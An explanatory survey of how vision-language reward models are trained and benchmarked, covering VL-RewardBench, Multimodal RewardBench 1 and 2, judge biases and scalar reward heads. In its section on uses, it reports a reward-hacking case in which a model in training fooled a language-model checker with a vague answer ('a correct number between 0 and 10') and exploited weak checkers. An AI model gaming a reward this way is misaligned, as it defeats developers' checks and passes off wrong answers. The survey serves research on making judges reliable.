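# Generative reward models for vision-language tasks: how they are trained, how they are tested and how reliable they are

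## What learned judges of image-based answers do

A multimodal reward model takes an image, a prompt and one or more answers, and estimates how good an answer is or which answer is better. Developers usually build one from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. They use its verdicts to rank systems, clean training data, pick the best of several answers and train other models. A judge is any learned model that scores or compares answers. It becomes a reward model when developers use its output to select answers or train another model. A generative reward model is a VLM that gives its verdict in words.

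*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a photo shows a bench in a park and the question asks for the park's name. The correct answer is simply that the image does not show the name. A more detailed answer gives a name and attributes it to an inscription on the bench, but the photo shows no such name. Human annotators chose the correct answer. A VLM with the same grading instructions chose the invented name, although when the researchers asked it the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined from the image.

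### Inputs and outputs

The judge receives the photo, the question, the two answers and the grading instructions, but usually not the correct answer. The instructions commonly ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. Zou and colleagues point out that only accuracy requires looking at the photo. Some tests also specify a criterion for choosing between the answers. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), each pair comes with a written preference that the judge must apply. If the criterion were which answer offers more information, the answer with the invented name should win.

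Some judges give each answer a single score. They use a scalar reward head, a small layer on top of a VLM that turns the model's internal state into a number. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final layer of a VLM with such a head. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer in each pair above that of the rejected one (the Bradley–Terry objective), so it determines only the differences between scores. If the plain answer gets 1.9 and the invented name 2.4, the judge prefers the invented name, but users can't tell why from the scores.

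A generative reward model instead writes out its choice, often after a critique. If the critique lists the inscription among the answer's merits, a reader can see at once what went wrong. This is slower, since the model has to produce the text piece by piece.

A verifier checks specific parts of an answer. It might take "the bench carries an inscription" as a separate claim and mark it false. For answers that contain a chain of reasoning, a process reward model scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome judges from process reward models by their inputs. An outcome judge computes one reward $r = R(p, \tau)$ from the problem $p$ and the full solution $\tau$, while a process reward model computes $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$ for step $i$ given the steps before it. *Improving Vision-language Models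 with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) applies this approach to perception, using a model that checks whether the visual content of a response, such as the location of an object, is right for the given image and question. Such checks show where an answer is wrong, whereas one overall score for the park answer would not identify the inscription as the error.

Developers also have to choose how many answers the judge evaluates at once. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two. Pointwise scoring scales better, since eight answers need eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Human votes have the same problem. When Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, merged some 94,000 human comparisons of answers about videos,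 they had to delete about 13,000 of 58,000 links to get a consistent order. A pointwise judge, however, has no second answer for comparison, which makes a fault such as an invented name less conspicuous. Yang and colleagues trained a scalar judge that processes all the candidates in one pass, which cut the time for four answers by a factor of up to 3.9.

### Four uses, and what an error costs in each

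To rank systems, evaluators have a judge compare many systems' answers to the same prompts, then order the systems by wins. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, built such a test from 500 prompts that real users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. The resulting ranking came close to the site's own leaderboard, which rested on more than 100,000 votes. Random errors do little harm to such a ranking because, over hundreds of prompts, they affect all systems about equally. A consistent bias does not average out, so if the judge reliably prefers an invented inscription to an admission of ignorance, systems that invent things will rank higher. Zang and colleagues found a milder bias in benchmarks that use a VLM such as OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, which tend to give inflated scores to overly long answers.

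Developers also use learned judges to filter training data. The judge scores each example, and the developers discard those with low scores. Zang and colleagues found that low scores went with hallucinations (statements that the image does not support), empty answers and images unrelated to the text. Discarding a good example does little harm when data are plentiful, but keeping a bad one is worse because an error, such as an invented park name, then enters the training set as an example of how to answer. A judge that regularly discards short, honest answers will also change what the next model learns, even if every example it keeps is correct.

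In Best-of-N selection, a policy (the model that produces the answers) generates N answers to one prompt, and the user gets the one that the judge rates highest. If the judge makes an error, the user gets one bad answer, but the policy does not change. The risk of an error grows with N, because more samples make it more likely that one contains a mistake the judge overrates. Suppose seven of eight samples correctly state that the name is not visible and the eighth invents one. A judge that overrates detail will pick the eighth, while a random choice would be correct seven times out of eight.

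A judge's errors do the most harm when its judgements are used to train a model. A judge can label preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It can also give rewards in reinforcement learning, where it scores the policy's answers and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces those that score above their group's average. A wrong label does limited damage in DPO because the pairs stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy keeps producing new answers and being rewarded for whatever the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that as the policy learns, it drifts towards answers unlike any in the judge's training data,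 so the judge has to extrapolate.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two VLMs, describes a model that learned to exploit a carelessly designed checker. After more than 500 training iterations, it answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the checker, itself a language model, accepted the answer. In another run, the developers combined a well-tuned checker for science and mathematics with poor checkers for other image questions. The model learned to fool one of the poor checkers, and after step 150 its results on science and mathematics benchmarks also fell sharply. This is one team's experience, and the same report cites studies in which even random rewards helped somewhat. But those gains came from steering models towards output patterns that already worked, so they offer little reassurance for training one model on many skills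 at once.

### How to score a judge

The usual test takes pairs of answers that people have already labelled and counts how often the judge agrees. With question $Q$, image $I$, the answer people chose $y^c$ and the answer they rejected $y^r$, accuracy over $n$ pairs is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\big]$$

where $f$ is the judge's pick and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. On the park pair the judge scores 0.

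A judge that must choose between two answers will be right 50% of the time if it guesses at random. *Omni-Reward* also has a setting that allows a tie, where a random guess among the three options is right a third of the time. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) takes much of its test from pairs that several small models had all misjudged, and some larger judges scored well below 50% on it. Scores that low mean that something in the pairs consistently leads these judges to the wrong answer.

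The highest score a judge can realistically reach may also be below 100%. When Chou and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 comparisons, the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time excluding ties and 59% including them. Those comparisons involved everyday preferences, which depend partly on taste. The park pair has a factually correct answer, so differences in taste would not explain a judge's mistake there.

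Judges can also favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on a test that always puts the better answer first, but about 50% on one that shuffles the order. To control for this, Li and colleagues ask for each verdict five times with the order shuffled at random and take the majority.

Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so the largest category has the most influence, while macro-averaged accuracy is the mean of the category scores. In *VL-RewardBench*, 749 of the 1,250 pairs concern hallucinations, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 72.5%, 64.2% and 50.8% on them respectively, which gives an overall accuracy of 67.2% and a macro average of 62.5%. The gap of nearly five points comes entirely from the mix of questions, so published figures are comparable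 only if they use the same kind of average.

### Why images make it harder

A judge of answers about images has to extract evidence from the picture and then use it in its verdict, whereas a judge of text-only answers can often find the evidence in the text it is given. Li and colleagues concluded that perception is the main bottleneck. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that turned on whether an object was present, while its average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the perception pairs were selected for having defeated small models and the reasoning pairs were not. Perception also does not explain the park bench case, in which the VLM could detect that the photo gave no name but did not base its verdict on that.

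A program can check the answers to some visual tasks, as it can with mathematical results or computer code. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes training methods that reward a model for how much its box around an object overlaps the correct box, how close its count is to the correct one, or how few edits separate its transcript from the text in the image. These rules have to fit the task. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, "43" and "43.0" count as the same answer to a mathematics problem but as different answers when the task is to copy text. All of these checks also need a reference, which somebody has to prepare for each image. A complete transcript of the writing in the park photo would expose the invented inscription, but ordinary photos come without transcripts.

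Open descriptions are harder still, because many different captions of one photo can be good. *ViCrit* (2025) plants a small error in a caption and rewards the model for finding it, so that a program can check the reply. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a caption to a language model that cannot see the image, and rewards the caption according to how many multiple-choice questions about the image that model then answers correctly. It uses this method because learned judges are biased towards long or short captions, which a policy soon exploits. Its own reward also needs a length penalty, because a long enough caption will cover more of the questions through length alone. Both methods replace the judge only for tasks designed around them, so a learned judge is still the practical option for arbitrary questions about an image.

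### Where these judges came from

Reward models were used for text before they were used for images. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains against the predictions. Liu and colleagues date the use of reward models in training large language models to around 2022. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied this method to a VLM to produce LLaVA-RLHF. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000 and told annotators to look for hallucinations first, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any. The reward model, which gave each answer a single number, still sometimes missed hallucinations, so they gave it extra facts, such as human-written captions of the image, and added a penalty for length.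 When asked where a photo was taken, the trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The paper presents this as an example of a more helpful answer, but the reference answer, based on a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan, supports only an airport in Houston.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made whether VLMs could judge at all a research question of its own. It had eleven models score single answers from 1 to 5, choose between two answers, and rank whole batches, and compared the results with labels that six of its authors had made by hand. The models did fairly well at choosing between two answers and poorly at scoring and ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best of them, matched the human choice in 77.3% of pairs without ties and 63.6% with ties, but its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.49. Several weaker models gave nearly every answer about 4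 out of 5. GPT-4V was also inconsistent when the tests were repeated. Over six runs, it gave the same verdict more than half the time for 67.5% of the pairs, and the same order for only 41.8% of the batches. Comparing two answers became the standard format of the multimodal benchmarks that followed.

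## How preference benchmarks are built and what judges score on them

Researchers mostly test multimodal judges on three sets of labelled preference pairs: VL-RewardBench (2024), Multimodal RewardBench (2025) and Multimodal RewardBench 2 (2026). GPT-4o scored about 66%, 72% and 60% on them respectively. Much of that difference comes from how the builders chose the pairs, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how each benchmark was built.

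### VL-RewardBench: pairs that small models got wrong

Li and colleagues drew the pairs for VL-RewardBench from seven existing datasets. The general pairs come from VLFeedback, where GPT-4V labelled the preferences and people checked some of them, and from WildVision, where users of an online demo voted. The hallucination pairs come from three datasets made for reducing hallucination. In one of these, POVID, the rejected answers are correct image descriptions with errors inserted. The reasoning questions come from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

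To find hard pairs, Li and colleagues had four small VLMs (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, a version of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge the general and hallucination pairs. Each model judged every pair three times with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. The researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. They argued that when several small models fail on the same pair, the cause is probably a weakness common to VLMs rather than a quirk of one model.

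Four models may also disagree with a label because the label is wrong. This kind of filter collects mislabelled pairs along with hard ones, so the accuracy of the final labels depends heavily on the human check that follows. Three authors removed pairs in which the "chosen" answer was worse, both answers were wrong, or the answers differed only in style. They also removed pairs with poor images or questions that needed more than graduate-level knowledge. Two more authors then reviewed the rest, which left 932 pairs, about a quarter. On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.56 for one pair of annotators, so some doubtful labels probably remain.

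GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers for the 318 reasoning pairs, which did not go through the small models. The researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%, so that length would not reveal which was better. GPT-4o then drafted a label for each pair, and the researchers checked it against the known correct answer. GPT-4o also got the highest score on these pairs, 70.5%. Its own draft labels could have raised that score. Checking them against the correct answers limits this effect, but when both answers in a pair were correct, the label depended on which had the more complete reasoning, and the draft could influence that decision.

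GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall in 2024, with a macro average of 62.4%, just behind Gemini-1.5-Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.3%, Meta's Llama-3.2-90B 56.2% and GPT-4o-mini 41.5%. Most of the open models scored below 50%.

The annotators also sorted 895 pairs by type of error. In 531 pairs the error was about whether an object was present, and in 184 it was about recognising something such as text, a position or a face. Most of the rest involved counting or visual attributes such as colour. Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs, about twice the average error rate on reasoning. Larger models improved more on perception than on reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL misjudged 55.9% of the counting pairs, against 74.1% for the 7-billion version, while scaling up reduced reasoning errors by an average of 6 percentage points.

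Li and colleagues concluded that scale helps perception more than reasoning, but the filter exaggerates this difference too. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filter models, so any other model, even one of equal quality, would tend to score higher than it on the perception pairs.

### What a score below 50% means

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% overall, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The low score comes from the general pairs (31.6%) and hallucination pairs (19.1%), all of which it had already failed during the filtering. It scored above zero on them only because its verdicts vary from run to run. On the reasoning pairs it scored 51.1%, about chance.

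The 28.3% therefore doesn't show how well the model judges ordinary pairs. As a control, Li and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks. All the judges did better on these, and the Gemini models scored above 95%, compared with 57.6% and 67.2% on the filtered set. VL-RewardBench measures performance on the small share of pairs that are hard to judge, so it is useful for comparing judges but doesn't estimate how often a judge errs in normal use.

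The scores of models not used in the filtering are more informative. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision got 22.4% of the hallucination pairs right and Mistral's Pixtral-12B got 25.9%. They made the same mistakes as the four models used in the filtering. If the filter had caught only those four models' quirks, these two should have scored well above 50%. VLMs from different developers must therefore share some tendency that leads them to choose the rejected answer, though the scores alone aren't enough to identify it.

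Scores below 50% also change the effect of voting. If a judge is right on each vote with probability 0.4 and the votes are independent, the majority of five votes is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{5-k} \approx 0.32$$

so voting makes it worse. Li and colleagues found it surprising that Qwen2-VL-72B and another open model, Molmo-72B, lost 1.7 and 2.6 points when they moved from one vote to five. But both models score below 50% on this benchmark, so a loss is what one would expect. (The losses are smaller than in the formula because a model's repeated votes on the same pair are far from independent.) GPT-4o, which is right more often than not, gained 2.4 points in macro average between one vote and seven. The results for the two open models are therefore weak evidence against voting on ordinary pairs.

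### How the protocol and the training data move the score

The way a judge is asked can affect its score more than the choice of model. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a test in which judges scored each VL-RewardBench answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counted as the judge's choice. GPT-4o got 79.9% this way, and Llama-3.2-11B got 76.6%, compared with 42.9% in the original pairwise test. The paper does not present these as VL-RewardBench results because they don't follow the published protocol. The benchmark's filter is a likely reason for the jump. It selected pairs on which the four small models failed when comparing two answers side by side, and a judge that never sees the answers together may avoid whatever misled them.

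Some published scores contain mistakes. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which presents a scalar judge and retests several others, reports that the developers of the judge R1-Reward had always placed the chosen answer first. R1-Reward scored 50.8% in the retest, although it also often repeated itself so much that the testers could not extract a verdict. Another judge, BaseReward, has a published overall accuracy of 82.2%, but its scores on the three categories (68.6%, 92.2% and 81.8%) would give about 86%. Its developers have not released the model, so nobody else can check which figure is right.

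Overlap with training data is a bigger problem, because the datasets used to build VL-RewardBench are also often used to train judges. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released version also appear in RLAIF-V, one of the three hallucination datasets. Their models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models that had never seen the data scored 60 to 64%. The lead disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

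Removing the duplicates doesn't fully solve this. The judge in *DT2IT-MRM* scored 83.5%, compared with 70.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same paper. The judge's training data included four of the five preference datasets behind the benchmark (RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and a WildVision dataset). The developers removed overlapping samples, but the judge still trained on pairs from the same sources, with the same kinds of planted or natural errors. Nearly 12 points of its 13-point lead come from the hallucination pairs, where it scored 91.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 71.8%. On the reasoning pairs, which have other sources, the two models tied at 76.7%. The judge is clearly good at spotting this type of hallucination, but it is much less clear whether it is a better judge than GPT-5.2 in general.

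### Multimodal RewardBench: answer keys and paid experts

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, which has 5,211 pairs in six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning (mathematics and code), safety, and short questions about images. They did not select pairs by whether judges failed on them.

For the two general domains, two of six VLMs, chosen at random, answered each prompt, and three annotators decided whether each answer was correct and which was better. If only one answer was correct, the pair went into the correctness domain. If both were correct or both were wrong, it went into the preference domain, where the label depends more on taste.

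For knowledge and mathematics, the researchers had one model answer each question ten times, then paired a response that reached the right final answer with one that did not. Because both responses came from the same model, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. Experts paid $250 an hour then read the reasoning behind each right answer and rejected 40% of these responses because the reasoning was flawed, even though the final answer was correct.

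Experts labelled fewer than half of the pairs in the benchmark, although Yasunaga and colleagues call it expert-annotated. The experts labelled the 2,421 general, knowledge and mathematics pairs, and the labels for the other 2,790 come from existing answer keys or from a program. For one set of coding pairs, for example, a program compiled the LaTeX code that a model had written and compared the result with the original image. These labels are easy to obtain and mostly objective, but many of the pairs are simple. In the 1,200 short visual questions, the rejected answer is often just a wrong option or number.

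In a pilot, all three experts gave the same verdict on an answer's correctness 61% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for major errors and omissions and ignore debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

The best judges in 2025 were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both scored 72.0%, followed by GPT-4o at 71.5%. The judges did best on short visual questions, scoring up to 87.2%. They did worse on code, where the best score was 65.1%, and on deciding whether a meme was hateful, where the best score was 60.6%.

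The other half of the safety domain tests social bias. A typical prompt shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor, and the right answer is "unclear". Llama-3.2-11B chose that answer only 20.9% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-13B 20.1%. The rest of the time, they preferred a definite answer that the photo did not support, as the judge did with the invented name of the park. Filtering did not push these scores below 50%, so they reflect a fault in the judges.

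The public release has only 4,711 pairs because the meme dataset's licence does not allow redistribution. Scores are higher without this hard category. Li, Fan and colleagues recalculated GPT-4o's result on the released pairs as 72.8%, but newer tables don't always use that figure. *DT2IT-MRM* lists GPT-4o at 70.8%, the plain average of its seven category scores, next to GPT-5.2 at 75.3%, an average that counts every pair equally. Counting every pair equally for both models shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 2.5.

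The social-bias pairs account for all of that 2.5-point gain. GPT-5.2 got 99.8% of them right, against 74.8% for GPT-4o, and this difference alone adds 2.7 points to the overall score. It may not reflect better judgement, since Li, Fan and colleagues found that some judges' scores on these pairs depend mainly on answer length. GPT-5.2 also improved on mathematics, from 67.6% to 78.2%, but fell from 69.0% to 57.5% on general preference. A small rise in overall accuracy can therefore hide large changes in opposite directions, and a developer who needs a judge for everyday descriptions would have reason to prefer GPT-4o.

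### Multimodal RewardBench 2: judging images as well as text

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to models that produce images as well as text. It contains 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. The judge compares images generated from a description in the first task and images edited on instruction in the second. In the third, interleaved generation, each answer mixes text and pictures, as in an illustrated how-to guide. The fourth, multimodal reasoning, consists of visual problems whose answers may include sketches that the model drew while working. This task is the closest of the four to ordinary questions about images.

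For the first three tasks, nine VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged every candidate pair in both orders. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They did this before any person had labelled the pairs, so the filter ignored whether the verdicts were right. It removes easy pairs without filling the benchmark with pairs the judges got wrong, and a score of 50% still roughly means guessing. But it also removes pairs that all nine judges got wrong, so these three tasks contain almost none of them. VL-RewardBench, by contrast, consists largely of such shared errors.

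Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which models produced the answers. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote was a tie. About half of the roughly 5,900 pairs remained, and the annotators agreed with one another on them 95.6% of the time.

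Hu and colleagues compare judges with this human level of more than 90%. That is a fair target for these pairs, because a judge that gets a quarter of them wrong is making mistakes where people largely agree. But the figure is high partly because the researchers removed disputed pairs, so we should not expect the same agreement on everyday comparisons. Experts agreed much less often in VisionArena, where nobody removed such pairs.

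The reasoning task needed a different procedure because its questions have correct answers. Annotators checked answers one at a time, and the researchers then paired them. In each pair, the chosen answer is correct, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. The rejected answer either is wrong or reaches the right result through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed. When both answers reach the right result, a judge has to check the reasoning steps to tell which is better.

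Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the judges that Hu and colleagues tested. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B was the best of the open models.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
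| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o scored close to chance on the reasoning pairs. Many existing benchmarks use it to grade answers, but Hu and colleagues warn that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models.

Older specialised reward models did badly too. ImageReward, trained on human preferences between generated images, scored 54.0% on the text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models learned from the output of earlier image generators and struggle with the subtler faults of recent ones. If so, a trained judge goes out of date as the models it evaluates improve.

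Separate scoring did worse than pairwise comparison here, the opposite of the result on VL-RewardBench. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.8% on the text-to-image pairs when it compared two images, but at most 62.1% when it scored each image alone. This fits the idea that VL-RewardBench is unusually hard for pairwise judges because pairwise judges selected its pairs, although the two tests also differ in subject matter.

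#### Pairs from the same model

In 57.4% of the pairs, both answers come from the same model, and these pairs were harder to judge on the three generation tasks. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. On interleaved answers, GPT-5's fell from 82.1% to 69.4%. This is probably because two models often differ in general quality, which is easy to notice, while two outputs of one model may differ only in a detail. The reasoning task didn't show this pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better there on pairs from the same model.

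The lower figures are the relevant ones for uses such as Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, where all the candidates come from a single policy, so the judge always faces the harder kind of comparison. Anyone who picks an image-generation judge by its overall score will tend to overestimate how well it does these tasks.

#### A preference for answers with pictures

In some of the reasoning pairs, one answer contains images and the other is only text. GPT-5 chose the better answer 88.2% of the time when that answer contained images, but only 38.9% of the time when it was text only, a gap of 49.3 points. The gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, another open model from Alibaba, and 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

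Hu and colleagues give a range of 27.7 to 49.3 points for the gap, but some of the other models they tested fall outside it. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 17.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did far worse than GPT-5. It chose the better answer at least 81.5% of the time when that answer had images, but at most 13.5% of the time when it did not. GPT-4.1 therefore usually picked the answer with images, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

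In training, this bias would reward a policy for adding sketches, whether or not they helped to solve the problem. A benchmark with only text answers could not have revealed it. The bias also lowers scores on the reasoning task, so they understate how well the models judge text. On a subset with text-only answers, GPT-5 scored 83.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9%, both more than 13 points above their results on the full task.

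### Benchmarks with sound, video and written criteria

Two other benchmarks, both named Omni-RewardBench, cover more kinds of input. The one in *Omni-Reward* has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks, ranging from questions about videos and audio clips to the generation of sound and 3D objects. It includes written criteria, so a judge that has learned one fixed idea of a good answer will fail when a criterion requires something else, even if it recognises everything in the image.

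Three doctoral students labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid and then another 15% because their preferences conflicted. With ties allowed, the best existing model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 66.5%, just ahead of Google's much smaller open model Gemma-3 27B with 65.1%. Judges did worst on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. *Omni-Reward* also presents a scalar judge that takes the criterion as part of its input. It scored 73.7% without ties and 65.4% with them. The score with ties is lower because the judge also has to recognise when two answers are equally good under the criterion.

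*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on judging answers that involve text, sound and images. It sorts the judges' failures into three kinds: misperceiving an input, letting one input dominate the others, and perceiving each input correctly but failing to combine them. The preference for answers with pictures resembles the second kind, except that those pictures are part of the answer rather than the question.

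### Which benchmarks still separate strong judges

The score gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 family models allows a rough comparison of the three main benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench and 2.5 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the earlier GPT-5 scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-4o.

An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues gives a clearer reason to distrust small differences on the older benchmarks. They trained a single linear layer on top of an unchanged 32-billion-parameter VLM to score real image captions above altered copies, for example with one colour changed. This simple judge scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above GPT-5.2's 70.2%, and 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 it scored only 59.9%, more than 12 points below GPT-5 and nearly 5 points below the same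 VLM when it generated its verdicts as text.

Most of VL-RewardBench consists of hallucination pairs, and some of those contain planted errors much like the altered captions, which helps explain the layer's seemingly odd result. The layer got 81.0% of the hallucination pairs right but only 47.5% of the general ones. A high overall score on VL-RewardBench can therefore come from one narrow skill. The benchmark is still useful for testing that skill if developers report the categories separately and have not trained on its sources.

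On Multimodal RewardBench, the strongest judges get nearly all the social-bias pairs right and do well on the short visual questions. These two groups make up more than a third of the released set, so the overall score dilutes the differences between good judges, which now come mainly from mathematics, knowledge and code. Li, Fan and colleagues estimate that it would take 13 times as many pairs to establish that their judge's 73.3% is better than GPT-4o's 72.8%.

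Newer results are scattered across papers that use different prompts, so they are hard to compare. The leaderboard on the VL-RewardBench website, *VLRewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), dates from May 2025. *RubricRM* (2026) gives Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores for several models from 2026, though not the newest ones from their makers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.8% on the text-to-image pairs and 71.7% on the editing pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B scored higher than both, at 72.7% and 73.7%.

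By these figures, GPT-5.4 would be a worse judge than GPT-5, which scored 70.5% and 73.8% in the original tests. A difference in prompts could explain this at least as well as a decline in the model. The same paper lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74.4% and 74.9%, the same numbers that Hu and colleagues published for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may not be a new measurement. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of around 70%, the sampling error is also nearly 3 points in either direction, which is enough to cover many of the gaps between these models.

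Small, specially trained judges have also caught up. *RubricRM* presents two 9-billion-parameter judges, one for text-to-image, which scored 72.0%, and one for editing, which scored 75.4%. The judge in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time and averaged 77.0% over all four tasks, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 0.7-point difference is too small to rank the two, but the MJ1 judge's base model had scored only 58.5%.

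The reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 separates general-purpose judges best. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro score nearly 28 points apart on it, compared with 10 to 15 points on the other three tasks. Some of the gap on the reasoning task reflects how strongly each judge favours answers with pictures. The text-only pairs are a better test for judges of text answers, but there are only about 350 of them, so the sampling error is close to 5 points for a judge with 70% accuracy.

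## Scalar reward heads and the text shortcuts they learn

Adding a scalar reward head is the simplest way to turn a VLM into a judge. These judges are fast, and some have scored above GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench. But they can reach high accuracy on familiar data mostly by using the wording of the answers, and their accuracy drops when the answers come from another source.

### From word prediction to a single score

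In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a projector converts these into a form that the language model can process. For each token (a word or part of a word), the language model computes a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar judge, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output:

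$$r = w^\top h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state after the model has processed the image, the question and one answer, $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $r$ is the answer's score. The new layer is tiny. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) count about 3,600 new weights in Skywork-VL Reward, a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

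*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Each token's state draws on all the tokens before it, so the last token's state can carry information about the image, the question and the whole answer. Zang and colleagues instead average the states of all tokens.

Developers then train the language model together with the new layer, but they usually leave the vision encoder unchanged to preserve what it learned from much larger collections of images. Preference training can therefore teach the judge to make better use of the visual information the encoder provides, but it can't teach the encoder to pick up details it misses.

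### Training on differences between scores

The training data are preference pairs. The model scores both answers in a pair separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss penalises it if the chosen answer does not come out clearly ahead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer gets 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3, the difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

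The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to one minus the probability. This factor is 0.31 in the first example but less than 0.01 once the gap reaches 5, so further training on a pair that the judge already separates by a wide margin changes the judge very little. If the wording alone is enough to produce that margin, training on the pair does little to make the judge use the image.

Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.1 and 6.3, but the difference, the probability and the loss stay the same. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on selecting answers across prompts, points out that the added constant can be different for every prompt. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs would change. So if an answer about a park scores 2.1 and an answer about a chart scores 1.3, the first is not necessarily better. Zang and colleagues found that their judge's average score differed between types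 of task.

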